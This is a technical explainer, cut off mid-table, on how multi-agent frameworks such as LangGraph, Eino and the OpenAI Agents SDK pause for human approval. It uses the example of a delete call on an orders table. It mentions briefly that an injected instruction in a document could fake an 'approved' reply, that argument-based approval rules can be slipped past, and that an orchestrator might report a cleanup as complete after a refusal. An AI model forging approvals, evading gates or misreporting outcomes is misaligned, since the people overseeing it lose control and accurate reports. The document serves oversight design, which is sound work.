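# How AI agents in a chain pause to ask a human: questions, approval interrupts and proof of approval

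## Agent chains and the ways they ask a person

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing one action after another. Many systems now contain several agents, where one gives part of its job to another, which may pass part of that to a third. An agent in such a chain may need a person to supply a missing fact or to permit an action that is hard to undo. The software then has to stop the agent, get the request to somebody who can answer it, and start the agent again with the answer. Agent frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and protocols (message formats that let programs from different makers exchange requests) do this in different ways, and in some designs the request never reaches a person.

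A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which gives the name of a function and the arguments to run it with, such as a delete function, a table and a date range. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats. According to Microsoft, its open-source library Microsoft Agent Framework repeats this cycle by default until the model returns a final answer, with a safeguard against endless loops. In AutoGen, the library that Agent Framework replaced, the standard assistant took a single turn unless the developer raised a limit. Because the software runs each call, it can hold the call back and ask a person first.

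A tool can itself be an agent. A subagent, or nested agent, is an agent that another agent starts; it receives a task from its caller and returns a result. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, the main reason to use one is to keep a side task from filling the main conversation with search results and logs that nobody will look at again. Each subagent works in its own context window (the stretch of text a model can take into account at one time), with its own instructions, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, for example, can search a codebase but cannot write or edit files. This separation makes it awkward for a subagent to ask the person a question, because the person's conversation is with the main agent, and what they said there reaches the subagent only if it was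 in the task or in a file the subagent loads.

The orchestrator is the agent at the top of the chain, which talks to the user and delegates the work. An application, such as a chat product, a script or a company's internal service, starts the orchestrator. The outermost run is that execution, including the nested agents running inside it.

Suppose Dana, who manages operations at an online shop, tells an orchestrator agent to clean up old data. The orchestrator calls a maintenance agent, which finds several candidates in the shop's systems and calls a database agent to deal with one of them, a table called `orders_2019`. The database agent's model then produces a call that would delete 41,200 rows. Dana can see only the orchestrator's replies in her chat window. The chain's designers have to decide who sees the request for permission, who answers it, and how the database agent can tell where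 the answer came from.

### Handing over the conversation, or waiting for a result

Dana's chain uses only one of the two common kinds of delegation, which OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* calls handoffs and agents as tools. In a handoff, a specialist takes over the conversation for its branch of the work, as when a triage agent passes a customer to a billing or refund agent. When an agent is used as a tool, the caller stays in charge. It calls the specialist like a function, waits for the result, and works that result into its own answer, as when a research assistant calls a summarizer. OpenAI recommends a handoff when the specialist should own the next response to the user, and an agent as a tool when the specialist has a bounded job.

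After a handoff, the billing agent can ask the customer for an invoice number in an ordinary reply, because its replies go to the customer. An agent running as a tool can't do this, because its final text is returned to the agent that called it. If the database agent finishes by writing "Should I delete these rows?", the maintenance agent's model receives that question as a tool result. The maintenance agent might pass the question up the chain, answer it on Dana's behalf, or treat the job as finished.

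The callers are also stuck in the meantime, because neither the orchestrator's call to the maintenance agent nor the maintenance agent's call to the database agent has returned. This was worse in AutoGen, where developers who wrapped agents as tools had to turn off parallel tool calls on the coordinating agent, because two simultaneous calls to the same agent instance could interfere with each other. With parallel calls off, the coordinator cannot make a second tool call while the first waits for a person. OpenAI advises starting with one agent where possible, partly because each split adds "approval surfaces", places where a person may have to approve something.

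### Questions, gates and elicitations

People speak loosely of an agent "asking for approval", which covers three mechanisms with different triggers.

The model chooses whether to ask a person a question. The developer gives the agent an ask-the-human tool, and the model decides when to call it, as with any other tool. Only text steers that choice. In LangChain, a widely used framework, the published source code includes a description of the human tool telling the model that it could ask for guidance when it got stuck or was unsure what to do next. A database agent with such a tool might ask whether the shop's accountants still need the 2019 orders, or it might just as easily delete them without asking.

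An approval gate stops every call to a function the developer has marked as needing approval, such as a delete function, regardless of the model's judgement. The person can then approve or reject the call. An older LangChain guide to LangGraph, the company's library for building agents as graphs of steps, describes two more options. The person can correct the arguments and let the call run, or write feedback that goes back to the model for another attempt. Microsoft, in its announcement of a March 2026 training session on its Agent Framework, treats questions within a workflow and tool approval as separate topics, and calls approval one of the most frequent reasons an agent requests human input.

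An elicitation is a structured request for the user's input from a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to agents through a protocol such as the Model Context Protocol. The server sends the request through the client, the program that called it, and can do so even if the model didn't request any input. For example, a database server that received Dana's delete call could wait to run it until someone typed the table's name into a form.

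These mechanisms also send the person's answer to different places. The answer to a question goes back into the model's text, where "yes" doesn't authorize anything by itself. The model may next delete the rows Dana had in mind, different rows, or none. The answer to a gate goes to the software, which runs or drops one particular call, and the answer to an elicitation goes to the server. So if Dana answers the database agent's question with "yes, go ahead" and the delete function also has a gate, she will see a second prompt. It may look redundant to her, but it is the only one that controls the deletion. Without a gate, nothing in the software connects her yes to any specific call. Frameworks tend to blur the distinction because one pause function often serves several purposes. LangGraph uses the same one for approving an action, editing saved state and collecting information.

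### Why pausing is hard

An ordinary function returns in milliseconds or seconds, but a person who is in a meeting may take much longer to answer. The simplest way to wait in Python, the language of most agent frameworks, is the built-in function `input()`, which shows a prompt in the terminal and does nothing more until somebody types a line. ZenML's *Human in the loop*, a vendor's tutorial, describes the problems with this. The half-finished run exists only in the memory of one process, so if the operator takes four hours to answer, the process has to keep running for four hours. A reboot or a new software release in that time destroys the run with no way to resume it. The answer can also come only from the one keyboard attached to that process.

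The remedy is to save the run's position to durable storage and let the process end. In ZenML's version, the agent calls an `ask_question` tool, the software stores a record of the wait, and the machine is free for other work. When an operator answers through a dashboard, a command line or a web request, the software reloads the run and the tool returns the answer as a slow function would. Each record also needs a name so the software can match an answer to its question. ZenML builds the name from the position of the call and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the question's text.

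That is manageable to build for one agent, but Dana's chain has three unfinished runs, each waiting on the one below, and the software has to rebuild all of them before her answer can reach the agent that needs it. *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, the design document for the CloudWeGo project's agent framework Eino, requires each component to determine whether to interrupt now, whether it has been interrupted before, and what the user should see about the interruption.

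### The console designs

Early frameworks mostly used simple methods to ask a person. LangChain's human tool, `HumanInputRun`, was a few lines of code that printed the model's question, called `input()` and returned the reply. In one sample run published by LangChain, a user asks the agent for the surname of a friend called Eric. The model calls the human tool with the question "What is Eric's surname?", receives "Zhu" from the keyboard and reports it as the answer. In another run, the model calls the tool for help attributing a quotation, and the person types "vini vidi vici" over three lines. The model calls the tool again with a statement giving the corrected Latin, and gets back "oh who said it". It then runs a web search and credits Julius Caesar. The tool returned whatever anyone typed to the model as an observation, with no record of who had typed it. Developers could also replace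 `input()` with any function they liked, and the model could not have detected the change.

AutoGen, which began as a research project at Microsoft Research, made the person a participant in the conversation. Its early versions had a general agent class, `ConversableAgent`, with a human component that could intercept incoming messages before the automatic replies handled them. AutoGen's tutorial lists three values for the setting that controlled this component, `human_input_mode`. With NEVER, the agent requests no human input. With TERMINATE, the default, it prompts only when a termination condition is met; if the person replies, the conversation continues and the count of automatic replies resets to zero. With ALWAYS, it prompts every time, and the person can skip, give feedback or end the conversation, according to the version of the tutorial kept by AG2, a fork of the project. An early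 Microsoft reference page documents the same setting for `UserProxyAgent`, the agent that stands in for the user.

These modes determine when a person gets a turn, regardless of what the agent is about to do. ALWAYS would have paused for Dana's delete, but also for every harmless message before it. TERMINATE would have prompted her only as the conversation was ending, quite possibly after the rows had been deleted.

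A later `UserProxyAgent` worked as a member of a team of agents. The team's rules gave it a turn either in a fixed order or when a selector picked it as the next speaker. On its turn, the whole team stopped until the user replied. According to Microsoft's documentation, this wait leaves the team in an unstable state that the application cannot save or resume. Microsoft recommends the method only for short exchanges, such as clicking a button to approve.

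For longer waits, the same page describes another pattern, in which the team ends its run, the application saves the team's state, and the person's reply starts a new run. In the page's example, an agent without a weather tool is asked about the weather in New York. It calls a function that hands the conversation to the user, which ends the run. The user replies that it is sunny, and the agent continues. This works well for a team that talks directly to a user. If the team is nested inside another agent, though, ending the run only returns control to the caller, which in Dana's case is another model.

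LangChain's *Making it easier to build human-in-the-loop agents with interrupt* (2024) describes `input()` as easy and intuitive but unusable in production, because it blocks the process and hardly works outside a command line. Its replacement, `interrupt`, looks like `input()` but saves the state of the run, so a paused run uses only storage and can resume months later on another machine.

The older code is no longer actively developed. The human tool belonged to the `langchain-community` package. In *Recommended migration path for tools and integrations following the langchain-community sunset?*, a post on LangChain's user forum, VaibhavBhinge wrote that the package's maintainers have announced its retirement and archived the repository. Microsoft's *AutoGen* is now community managed and closed to new features, according to its project page, which directs new users to Agent Framework. Microsoft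 (2026) advertised in February that Agent Framework offers workflows with saved checkpoints and support for human input, and says the framework reached version 1.0 on April 2, 2026. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft wanted a single framework in place of several, so blocking on the console was probably not what ended AutoGen.

The habit of calling a reply "human" because of the slot it arrives in has survived from that period. LlamaIndex, another agent framework, has a `HumanResponseEvent` for passing an answer back into a paused workflow. Its tutorial tells developers that they can collect the answer however they like, and suggests a graphical interface, audio, or "another, separate agent". The event carries a user name, but the sample code copies that name from the request.

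### Five views, and where they part

Current systems no longer rely on the keyboard, and their designers disagree about what should replace it. They hold five views on what should happen to the database agent's request.

- Every pause should travel to the top: the framework suspends the chain and hands the request to the application that started the outermost run, which shows it to Dana.
- Only the orchestrator should put questions to Dana, so a database agent that lacks an answer reports the gap to its caller and leaves the asking to the top.
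- Each program should relay the request to its own client in a standard message, until it arrives at one that can show Dana a prompt.
- The request should leave the chain and go to Dana by a separate channel, such as a browser page or a notification on her phone.
- Dana should get fewer requests to begin with, because standing approvals (decisions that also cover later calls), permissions inherited from the calling agent, and automatic classifiers settle most calls without her.

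A single product can combine several of these. For example, it can send approvals to the top of the chain but not let its subagents ask questions. The views differ on two questions.

One question is whether the request arrives and the work resumes correctly. A prompt can get lost between the database agent and Dana's chat window, or her answer can reach the wrong paused call. In LangGraph, resuming also reruns any code that comes before the pause in the same step, so a badly placed action can happen twice.

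The other question is whether the database agent can verify that an accountable human gave the approval, meaning an identified person who has the authority to permit the deletion and can be held to that decision. To do so, it needs evidence it can check. If it receives only the word "approved", it can't tell whether Dana clicked a button, the maintenance agent's model guessed what she wanted, or a document that one of the agents read along the way contained an instruction to send that word. Even a real click from Dana might not be enough, since she manages operations and the shop may leave decisions about order records to its head of finance.

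## Carrying every pause to the top of the chain: interrupt and resume in LangGraph and Eino

LangGraph and Eino carry every pause to the top of the chain without passing it through the models along the way. When a nested agent pauses, the framework also stops every agent above it, saves the state of all of them, and hands the request to the application that started the outermost run. The models of the orchestrator and the maintenance agent don't run again until an answer comes back, so neither can drop or reword the request. Dana sees whatever the database agent's code put in the request.

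A LangGraph program is a graph whose steps, called nodes, are functions that read a shared state and return changes to it. A typical agent has one node that calls the model and another that runs the tools the model chose. One graph can run inside another as a subgraph, and Dana's chain is three graphs deep. According to LangChain, interrupts reach the top-level graph "regardless of nesting".

### How a LangGraph run stops and starts again

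The developer calls the function `interrupt()` at the point in a node or tool where a person should decide. Its argument, the payload, can be any value that fits in JSON, a common text format for data. The database agent's delete tool might look like this:

```python
@tool
def delete_rows(table: str):
    email_finance(f"Deletion of {table} is awaiting approval")
    answer = interrupt({
        "action": "delete_rows",
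        "table": table,
        "rows": count_rows(table),
    })
    if answer == "approve":
        run_delete(table)
        return f"Deleted {table}"
    return "The user declined the deletion"
```

On the first pass no answer exists yet, so `interrupt()` raises a `GraphInterrupt` exception that carries the payload, according to *interrupt*, LangChain's reference entry for the function. A Python exception stops the function that raised it, then that function's caller, and so on until some code catches it, so nothing below the `interrupt()` line runs. *LangGraph 中断恢复机制*, a Chinese-language walk-through of the framework's source code, describes the exception as a control signal, so LangGraph doesn't retry the step as it would a failed one.

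A nested graph raises the exception again, which passes it into the parent's code. The outermost graph catches it, saves a checkpoint (a stored copy of the run's state) and returns the payload to the application. In Dana's chain, the exception leaves the database agent's graph and stops the maintenance agent's tool, which was waiting for a result. It then leaves the maintenance agent's graph and stops the orchestrator's tool in the same way. The application finds the table name and the 41,200 rows in the result, under the key `__interrupt__`.

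To resume the run, the application needs a checkpointer, the component that writes checkpoints, and a thread ID, a name the application chooses for the run. In production, the checkpointer should use a database. LangChain's *Interrupts*, the main guide to the feature, compares the thread ID to a cursor. Using the same ID loads the saved run, and using a new one starts an empty run.

When Dana clicks approve, the application calls the outermost graph again with the same thread ID and `Command(resume="approve")` in place of ordinary input. LangGraph stores the answer with the paused task and starts the interrupted node again. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer, and the tool deletes the rows.

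Ordinary code in the chain can still lose the request. Python programmers often wrap code that may fail in a handler that catches every exception, including `GraphInterrupt`. The pause then never reaches the graph, so LangChain warns against calling `interrupt()` inside code wrapped this way. The exception also travels through the parent's code, so a catch-all handler around the maintenance agent's call to the database agent would probably catch it too, and its author may not know the delete tool exists.

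### What a nested graph needs before it can pause

The outermost graph must have a checkpointer, which its subgraphs normally inherit. The developer controls this inheritance with a three-mode setting on each subgraph.

In the default, per-invocation mode, each call to the subagent starts fresh but can pause and resume. LangChain recommends this mode for most systems with several agents, including those that call subagents as tools. In per-thread mode, the subagent also remembers earlier calls on the same thread, which suits a research assistant that builds up knowledge over several exchanges. However, a model can't call the same per-thread subagent twice in parallel, because both calls would write their checkpoints to the same place. Per-thread mode would break, for example, if the maintenance agent called the database agent for two tables at once. A stateless subgraph saves no checkpoints,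 so it runs like a plain function, can't pause, and has to start over after a crash.

Even experienced users have been unsure how the inheritance works. In *Subgraph checkpointing*, a thread on LangChain's forum, Galaxyvintage asked whether the parent's checkpointer would track a subgraph that a node builds and calls on the fly, even after a restart. A respondent first answered that it would not and that the subgraph would start over unless it had its own checkpointer. The same respondent then gave only the parent a checkpointer, found that the subgraph's progress was saved in the same database, and traced the reason in the source code. LangGraph puts the parent's checkpointer and a label for the current task into a hidden configuration, and any graph the node calls inherits it. One resume command to the parent therefore resumes both.

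The pause fails without a checkpointer. In the forum post *Does LangGraph support using HITL within subgraphs?* (HITL means "human in the loop"), fanlei shared a subgraph that called `interrupt()` to no effect. The program had no checkpointer or thread ID, and the parent's node looked for the interrupt in the subgraph's return value and tried to handle it there. The reply added a checkpointer and a thread ID, and moved the handling to the code that calls the outermost graph.

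An application can normally inspect the saved state of a nested graph, for instance to show the person what the agent did before it asked. LangChain documents that this fails when a tool function calls the subgraph, as in Dana's chain, because LangGraph can't find the subgraph by examining the parent. The interrupt still reaches the top, but Dana's application can't look up why the database agent picked `orders_2019`, so the payload has to contain everything she needs to decide. An application that streams the run can collect the nested agents' messages as they appear, but it has to do this before the pause.

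### The email that goes out twice

The delete tool above emails the finance team before it pauses. This is a bug because LangGraph reruns the interrupted node from its start when the run resumes, which sends the email again.

On the first pass the tool sends the email, counts the rows and pauses. Dana approves four hours later. The orchestrator's node starts again from the top and calls the maintenance agent. That agent's interrupted node also starts again and calls the database agent, whose tool node does the same. The tool sends the email a second time and recounts the rows. Then `interrupt()` returns "approve" and the deletion runs. The finance team now has two emails about one request, and the second, which says the deletion is awaiting approval, arrived moments before the rows were deleted.

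The replay affects every level. LangChain notes that when a node calls a subgraph that pauses, any code before that call in the parent's node runs again on resume. So if the maintenance agent's tool writes a log entry before calling the database agent, the log gets two entries. The developer who wrote the logging code may never have used `interrupt()`, since the pause is in another team's agent.

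Nodes that have finished do not run again when the graph resumes. In the usual layout, the checkpoint already contains the model's choice of tool call when the tool pauses, so the call Dana approves is the call that runs. If a developer puts the model call and the `interrupt()` in the same node, the model generates its output again after her approval, and the new output may contain a different table.

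LangChain gives several fixes. An operation can safely stay before the pause if it is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting a record's status to "pending approval" is idempotent, while adding a new line to a log isn't. Sending an email isn't idempotent either, but the tool can record a unique key for each request in a database and skip the message if the key already exists. *LangGraph 中断恢复机制* suggests a simpler version in which the node sets a flag in the graph's state once it has made the call. That probably doesn't work when the pause is in the same node, because nodes change the state by returning updates and the exception stops this one before it returns anything. The flag is therefore missing when the node runs again.

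Another fix is to move the side effect below the pause. The email would then go out once, after Dana answers, but that is too late to notify the finance team that a decision is pending. Sending the email in a separate node that finishes before the approval node begins keeps the original message and timing.

Moving a side effect below the pause doesn't always stop it from repeating, as LangChain's own example shows. Its `send_email` tool asks first and sends afterwards, as recommended, and its tool node runs all the calls in the model's last message one after another. Suppose the model calls `send_email` twice in one message. The person approves the first email, which goes out, and the node pauses for the second. When the person approves that one, the node starts again, `interrupt()` returns the saved approval for the first email, and the first email goes out again. Under LangGraph's replay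 rules, any side effect between two pauses in the same node can repeat this way.

Replay gets worse when a node keeps asking in a loop until it gets a valid answer. LangChain says the first resume replays one round, the second replays two, and so on, so n resumes replay n(n+1)/2 rounds in all. It recommends one `interrupt()` per run of the node, with the graph looping back to the node when an answer is invalid.

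A long wait can also leave the agent with stale facts. Dana might approve Friday's request on Monday, after the accountants have asked to keep the table. The current guide advises developers to reread prices, stock or policies after a long pause, before the action. It also warns that if a node fails after its action but before it finishes, LangGraph may repeat the action when it retries the node. The delete tool should therefore recheck the table after `interrupt()` returns, and the database should reject a repeated request.

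### Matching answers to questions

If a node pauses several times, LangGraph matches the saved answers to the `interrupt()` calls by order. This works only if the node makes the same calls in the same order on every replay.

Suppose the database agent loops over a list of old tables and asks about each in turn. At the first pause, the list starts with `orders_2018`, and Dana approves. If the node rebuilds the list on replay and `orders_2018` has meanwhile dropped off, `orders_2019` is now first, and her approval is applied to it instead. This can happen without a model rewording anything, and the record still shows that Dana said yes. LangChain includes this kind of loop in its examples of what to avoid, because the number or order of questions can change between runs.

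Parallel branches need another method, because they have no fixed order. If the orchestrator starts the database agent and a file-cleanup agent together and both pause, the application receives two interrupts, each with its own identifier. It resumes with a map that pairs each identifier with an answer, such as "approve" for the table and "reject" for the files. LangChain's *LangGraph v0.4* introduced these maps for tool calls that run in parallel and pause out of order. According to *LangGraph 中断恢复机制*, if several interrupts are pending and the application sends a single bare answer, LangGraph raises an error because it can't match the answer to a question.

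Meanwhile the whole run is on hold. In *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript wanted one slow node to wait while the others carried on. The reply was that `interrupt()` pauses a run, and that work meant to continue independently needs its own run.

LangChain's ready-made approval gate, `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware`, can now pause once for each tool call, so that the person answers each by its identifier. LangChain released this mode for JavaScript on October 15, 2026. Batching the calls is still the default, but LangChain recommends the new mode for new agents and plans to make it standard in the next major release. In the new mode, a person can edit a call's arguments but can't switch it to a different tool.

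Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* lists two further changes in version 1.2.20, released November 5. Each `interrupt()` call within a task now has its own identifier, and a new strict mode refuses answers to questions that are no longer open. *LangGraph 中断恢复机制* describes an earlier version in which each key in the map of answers came from the task's position in the graph, so two successive questions in one task would have shared a key. Without these changes, if Dana's browser had sent her first "approve" twice, the second copy could have answered the next question before she saw it. Developers have also reported faults in resuming itself, such as a nested-graph regression that NewReleases' *pypi langgraph 1.2.6* lists as fixed.

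### Eino: an address for every pause

Eino, which is built for Go, takes the same approach but exposes the mechanism to the developer. Each pause has an address, which is the path from the outermost component to the one that stopped. For a pause in the database agent, the address would be roughly `agent:orchestrator;agent:maintenance;agent:database;tool:delete_rows`. According to CloudWeGo, Eino uses the address to attach saved state to the right component, direct the answer to that component, and show the user where in the chain the request arose.

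The application receives a list of interrupt points. Each entry holds an identifier made from the address, the information meant for the user, a link to the parent component's entry, and a flag that marks the component where the pause began. The flag is useful because parents can add their own messages. In CloudWeGo's example, a parent adds "A sub-agent needs attention". If the application showed Dana only that message, she wouldn't see the table or the row count.

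Go programs usually return errors to the caller instead of raising exceptions, so in Eino a pause moves up the chain as a return value. The component that pauses returns a special signal. Any component that runs others must check for this signal, wrap it in a composite interrupt along with its own state, and return the result to its own caller. A composite interrupt can hold several signals, so a parent whose two subagents have both paused passes them up together, and the framework unpacks them into one flat list. Eino's built-in tool runner does the wrapping itself, but the author of a custom coordinating agent has to write that code. If the maintenance agent were custom code that checked only for ordinary results, Dana's prompt would stop there. In LangGraph, the pause is an exception, which passes up through the code in between unless a handler catches it.

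Like LangGraph, Eino reruns the interrupted component on resume, but Eino also lets the component check whether it paused earlier and whether the current answer is meant for it. The approval tool in CloudWeGo's *Interrupt & CheckPoint Manual* handles three cases. If the tool has not paused before, it saves the call's arguments and pauses. If it has paused but the answer is for another component, it pauses again with the same saved arguments. If the answer is for this tool, it runs the call with the saved arguments or, if the person refused, returns their reason.

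In this layout, Dana's email would sit in the branch for the first visit and go out once, even if she answered the file-cleanup request first and the delete tool had to pause a second time. The saved arguments also tie the action to what she saw. In LangChain's looser `send_email` example, the resume value may replace the recipient, subject and body, so a person can correct a mistake, but whatever program sends the answer can also change the message.

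In exchange, developers who use Eino have more to get right. Eino doesn't save the input of a node that pauses itself, so the node must store any input it needs when it runs again. A component that receives no answer must interrupt again, or its saved state is lost. The graph must also have the same structure when it resumes, which matters if the company releases a new version of the maintenance agent while Dana is in her meeting.

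### Pauses that the application's developers never planned for

The main objection to this approach is that the application receives requests from agents its developers know nothing about. LangChain presents subgraphs as a way for separate teams to work independently, since the parent graph's developers need to know only the subgraph's input and output formats. Neither format covers interrupt payloads. When the database team adds a pause to its delete tool, the request skips the maintenance agent and arrives in a chat application whose developers have never seen that tool.

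Besides confusing people, the mismatch can turn a rejection into an approval. LangChain's guide contains two approval examples that expect different answers. One is a node that goes ahead if the answer is true and cancels if it is false. The other is the email tool, which expects a small structure such as `{"action": "approve"}`. An application built for the email tool might send `{"action": "reject"}` when Dana clicks "reject". If that answer reached the approval node, the action would go ahead, because Python treats any non-empty dictionary as true.

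Defenders of the approach can reply that the application doesn't need to know the agent if the request describes the answer it expects. Since version 1.2.12, LangGraph developers can attach a response schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted answer, to an interrupt. The application can build a form from the schema without knowing which agent asked. LangGraph also checks the answer against the schema and produces an error if the shape is wrong, so the application can try again. LangChain's per-call approval gate includes such a schema with every request and rejects invalid answers before saving them. An application that still can't interpret a request can leave the run paused, and the rows stay where they are.

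This answers much of the objection, but the schema is optional, and without one any answer passes unchecked. LangGraph also skips the check if the developer supplies the schema as a plain JSON description instead of a Python type. And checking an answer's form doesn't determine who should be asked, so the chat application shows the prompt to whoever is logged in, even if the decision belongs to the head of finance.

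An exception can't travel through a network connection, so if the database agent runs on another company's server, its pause has to be sent as a message before it can join the chain. LangChain's *Changelog* lists one way to do this, a beta feature from September 1, 2026 that turns a tool server's elicitation into an ordinary `interrupt()`. Other frameworks, such as the OpenAI Agents SDK, give the application a list of pending tool calls to approve.

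A pause that reaches the top of the chain may still not reach a person, because the payload goes to whatever program started the outermost run, which could be a scheduled script. The delete tool above would accept "approve" from any program that can resume the thread.

For companies that keep approvals in a separate system, such as a ticketing tool, LangChain's current guide recommends filing the request there in one node, saving its reference number, and pausing in a separate node. When the run resumes, the agent looks up the request in the ticketing system and treats the resume value only as a sign that somebody has come back. If the request is still pending, the agent pauses again. If the permission could have changed in the meantime, the agent confirms it before acting. If a withdrawal must take effect immediately, the system that carries out the action should do the check. This way,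 a stray "approve" sent to Dana's paused run would not delete anything while the ticket was still waiting for the head of finance.

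## Collecting approvals on the outermost run: the OpenAI Agents SDK and similar frameworks

The OpenAI Agents SDK also brings every request to the application that started the outermost run. Developers declare that a tool needs approval, whereas in LangGraph they call `interrupt()` inside a tool or step. The SDK checks whether a tool needs approval before running any of its code. If so, the run stops and returns a list of the tool calls waiting for a decision.

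### From declaration to decision

In the JavaScript version of the SDK, the two lower agents in Dana's chain might look like this:

```typescript
const deleteRows = tool({
  name: 'delete_rows',
  description: 'Delete all rows of a table',
  parameters: z.object({ table: z.string() }),
  needsApproval: true,
  execute: async ({ table }) => runDelete(table),
});

const databaseAgent = new Agent({
  name: 'Database agent',
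  tools: [deleteRows],
});

const maintenanceAgent = new Agent({
  name: 'Maintenance agent',
  tools: [
    databaseAgent.asTool({
      toolName: 'database_agent',
      toolDescription: 'Handles old tables in the shop database',
      needsApproval: true,
    }),
  ],
});
```

The orchestrator has the maintenance agent as a tool in the same way, but without `needsApproval`.

`needsApproval` is either `true` or a function that reads the call's arguments and returns true or false. According to OpenAI, the SDK evaluates it when a call is about to run. If the call needs approval and the run holds no decision about it yet, the SDK records an approval item instead of executing the call. The run pauses at the end of that turn, and its result contains all the pending items in an array called `interruptions`.

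Each item gives the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, so the application can ask Dana whether the database agent may use `delete_rows` on `orders_2019`. The application records her decision with `state.approve(item)` or `state.reject(item)`, then runs the orchestrator again with that state in place of new input. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* treats this as the same run, not a new user turn, so the model doesn't have to propose the approved call again. A rejection can include a message, which the model receives as the result of that call. OpenAI shows the same steps in Python, except that the application first gets the state by calling `to_state()` on the result.

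This avoids one of LangGraph's difficulties. Every request has the same form, whichever team wrote the tool. The application answers by calling one of two methods, so it can't turn a rejection into an approval by sending data in the wrong shape.

The uniform form also gives Dana less information. The item contains the arguments the model wrote, which here include only the table's name and not the row count of 41,200. The application could look up the count, but then its developers would need to know about `delete_rows` after all. The database team could make the row count an argument, but the model would fill it in and might get it wrong.

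The email to the finance team would no longer go out twice, because none of the tool's code runs before the decision, but it would go out only after Dana had approved. If the finance team needs to know that a decision is pending, the application has to tell them when it finds the item in the list.

An approval rule that checks a tool call's arguments depends on how the model writes them. In OpenAI's example, a weather tool needs approval only if the location equals `San Francisco`. A user asks about Oakland and San Francisco, a general agent hands the question to a data agent, and only the San Francisco call waits for approval. If the model wrote "SF" instead, the call would run without approval. If the shop required approval only for tables whose names start with `orders`, a call for `archive.orders_2019` would also run without approval. For deletions, setting the rule to `true` is safer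 because every call then needs approval.

### Permission to delegate and permission to delete

OpenAI says the list of pending approvals covers the whole run, including tools that belong to an agent reached through a handoff and tools inside an agent that runs as a tool. OpenAI's *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, the Korean edition of the Python guide, gives the same rule. The application approves or rejects nested items on the outermost result, then resumes the original top-level agent. Dana's application therefore passes the orchestrator back to the SDK, even though the item names the database agent.

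With the code above, Dana gets two prompts. The maintenance agent's model calls `database_agent` with a task, perhaps "Remove order data that is past its retention date". That call needs approval, so the run pauses before the database agent starts. Dana approves, and the application resumes the orchestrator. On its first turn, the database agent's model writes a `delete_rows` call for `orders_2019`, which produces a new item, and the run pauses again.

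Dana has to approve twice because the two prompts cover different actions. Approving the delegation lets the database agent start and use any of its tools that have no gate. She can't tell from the task which table the agent will pick, and only the prompt for `delete_rows` shows it. If the developers want a single prompt, it should be the one on `delete_rows`, because that gate applies whichever agent delegated the work. A gate on the delegation makes sense when starting the agent is itself risky, for example because it would send customer data to an outside company.

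A refusal also has different effects at the two levels. If Dana rejects the delegation, the database agent never starts, and the maintenance agent's model receives the rejection text. If she rejects the deletion with the message "The accountants still need this table", the database agent's model receives that message. It might then propose deleting another table, which would trigger another approval prompt, or finish with a summary for the maintenance agent. The approval flow doesn't require the summary to mention her refusal, so the orchestrator could tell Dana that the cleanup is complete.

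OpenAI's guardrails, which are automatic checks on input, output or tool calls, don't reach as far down the chain. An input guardrail runs only for the first agent and an output guardrail only for the agent that writes the final answer, so neither would check the database agent's call. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

### Deciding only some of the items

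Suppose the database agent's model writes two calls in one turn, to delete `orders_2018` and `orders_2019`. Dana approves deleting `orders_2018` but wants to ask the accountants about `orders_2019`. The application can resume the run without waiting for her second decision. OpenAI says that calls with a decision can continue, while the others stay in `interruptions` and pause the run again. `orders_2018` could be deleted within seconds, while the agents above still wait for her decision on `orders_2019`.

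This works well if the calls are independent. But the model might instead have written one call to copy the `orders_2019` table to an archive and another to delete the table. If Dana approved the deletion and left the copy for later, the SDK could delete the table before it was copied. An application can prevent this by resuming only after Dana has approved or rejected every call.

A single item can also cover several actions. When an agent operates a computer, newer models can put a sequence such as a mouse move and a click into one call. The SDK applies the approval rule to each action, but the person may get one prompt for the whole sequence. OpenAI tells developers who build these prompts to handle both the newer list of actions and the older single-action field. An interface that reads only the older field might not show everything the person is approving.

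### Saved runs and long waits

If Dana is in a meeting, the application can turn the state into text with `toString()`, store it in a database and shut down. Later it calls `RunState.fromString(orchestrator, text)` to rebuild the run. The text contains the approvals so far and the unfinished nested runs, so the maintenance agent and the database agent don't have to start over. The text also contains the application's own context data, so OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of that data. The SDK leaves out the keys for its tracing service by default.

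The SDK uses the agent names in the saved text to find the agents again, so every agent in the chain needs a unique name. Duplicates raise an error when the application saves or loads the run. If two teams each contributed an agent called "Database agent", the error might first appear when the application tries to save Dana's request.

Unique names don't help if the code behind them changes while Dana's request is pending, for example because the shop releases a new version of the maintenance agent or upgrades the SDK. OpenAI recommends that developers store a version number with each saved run, install two versions of the SDK side by side and send each run to the matching code. Developers have to write the code that chooses the version themselves.

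The application also has to track which copy it has used. If Dana opens the request in two browser tabs and the application resumes the same text from each, the deletion would presumably run twice, because both runs would start at the same undecided call.

### Open questions don't fit the approval flow

Dana can approve a call, or reject it and give a reason. But if the database agent needs to know whether the accountants still use the 2019 orders, there is no risky call for her to decide on. She could answer in a rejection message, but that would also stop the call she was rejecting.

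A developer can get around this with an ask-the-human tool that needs approval. The application shows the pending item as a question, stores Dana's reply where the tool can read it, and approves the call. The tool then returns her reply to the model. Without the approval step, the tool would block while it waited for her reply, as `input()` does.

### Microsoft, Google, Strands and OpenRouter

Four other frameworks also stop, return a description of what is pending, and take the answer in a later call. Microsoft Agent Framework can require approval for individual functions, as Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* covers the approval step in the Agent Development Kit (ADK), its library for building agents. Strands Agents is an open-source library from Amazon Web Services. OpenRouter, which sells access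 to many companies' models through one interface, announced its version in *Human-in-the-Loop Tools for the Agent SDK*.

| Framework | What pauses the run | How the answer gets back | What the documentation says about agents inside agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction` in C#, `approval_mode="always_require"` in Python | A new run, with the response in a user message | Nothing in Microsoft's approval tutorial |
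| Google ADK | `require_confirmation` on a tool, or `request_confirmation()` inside it | A function response with the request's identifier | Nothing in Google's confirmation guide |
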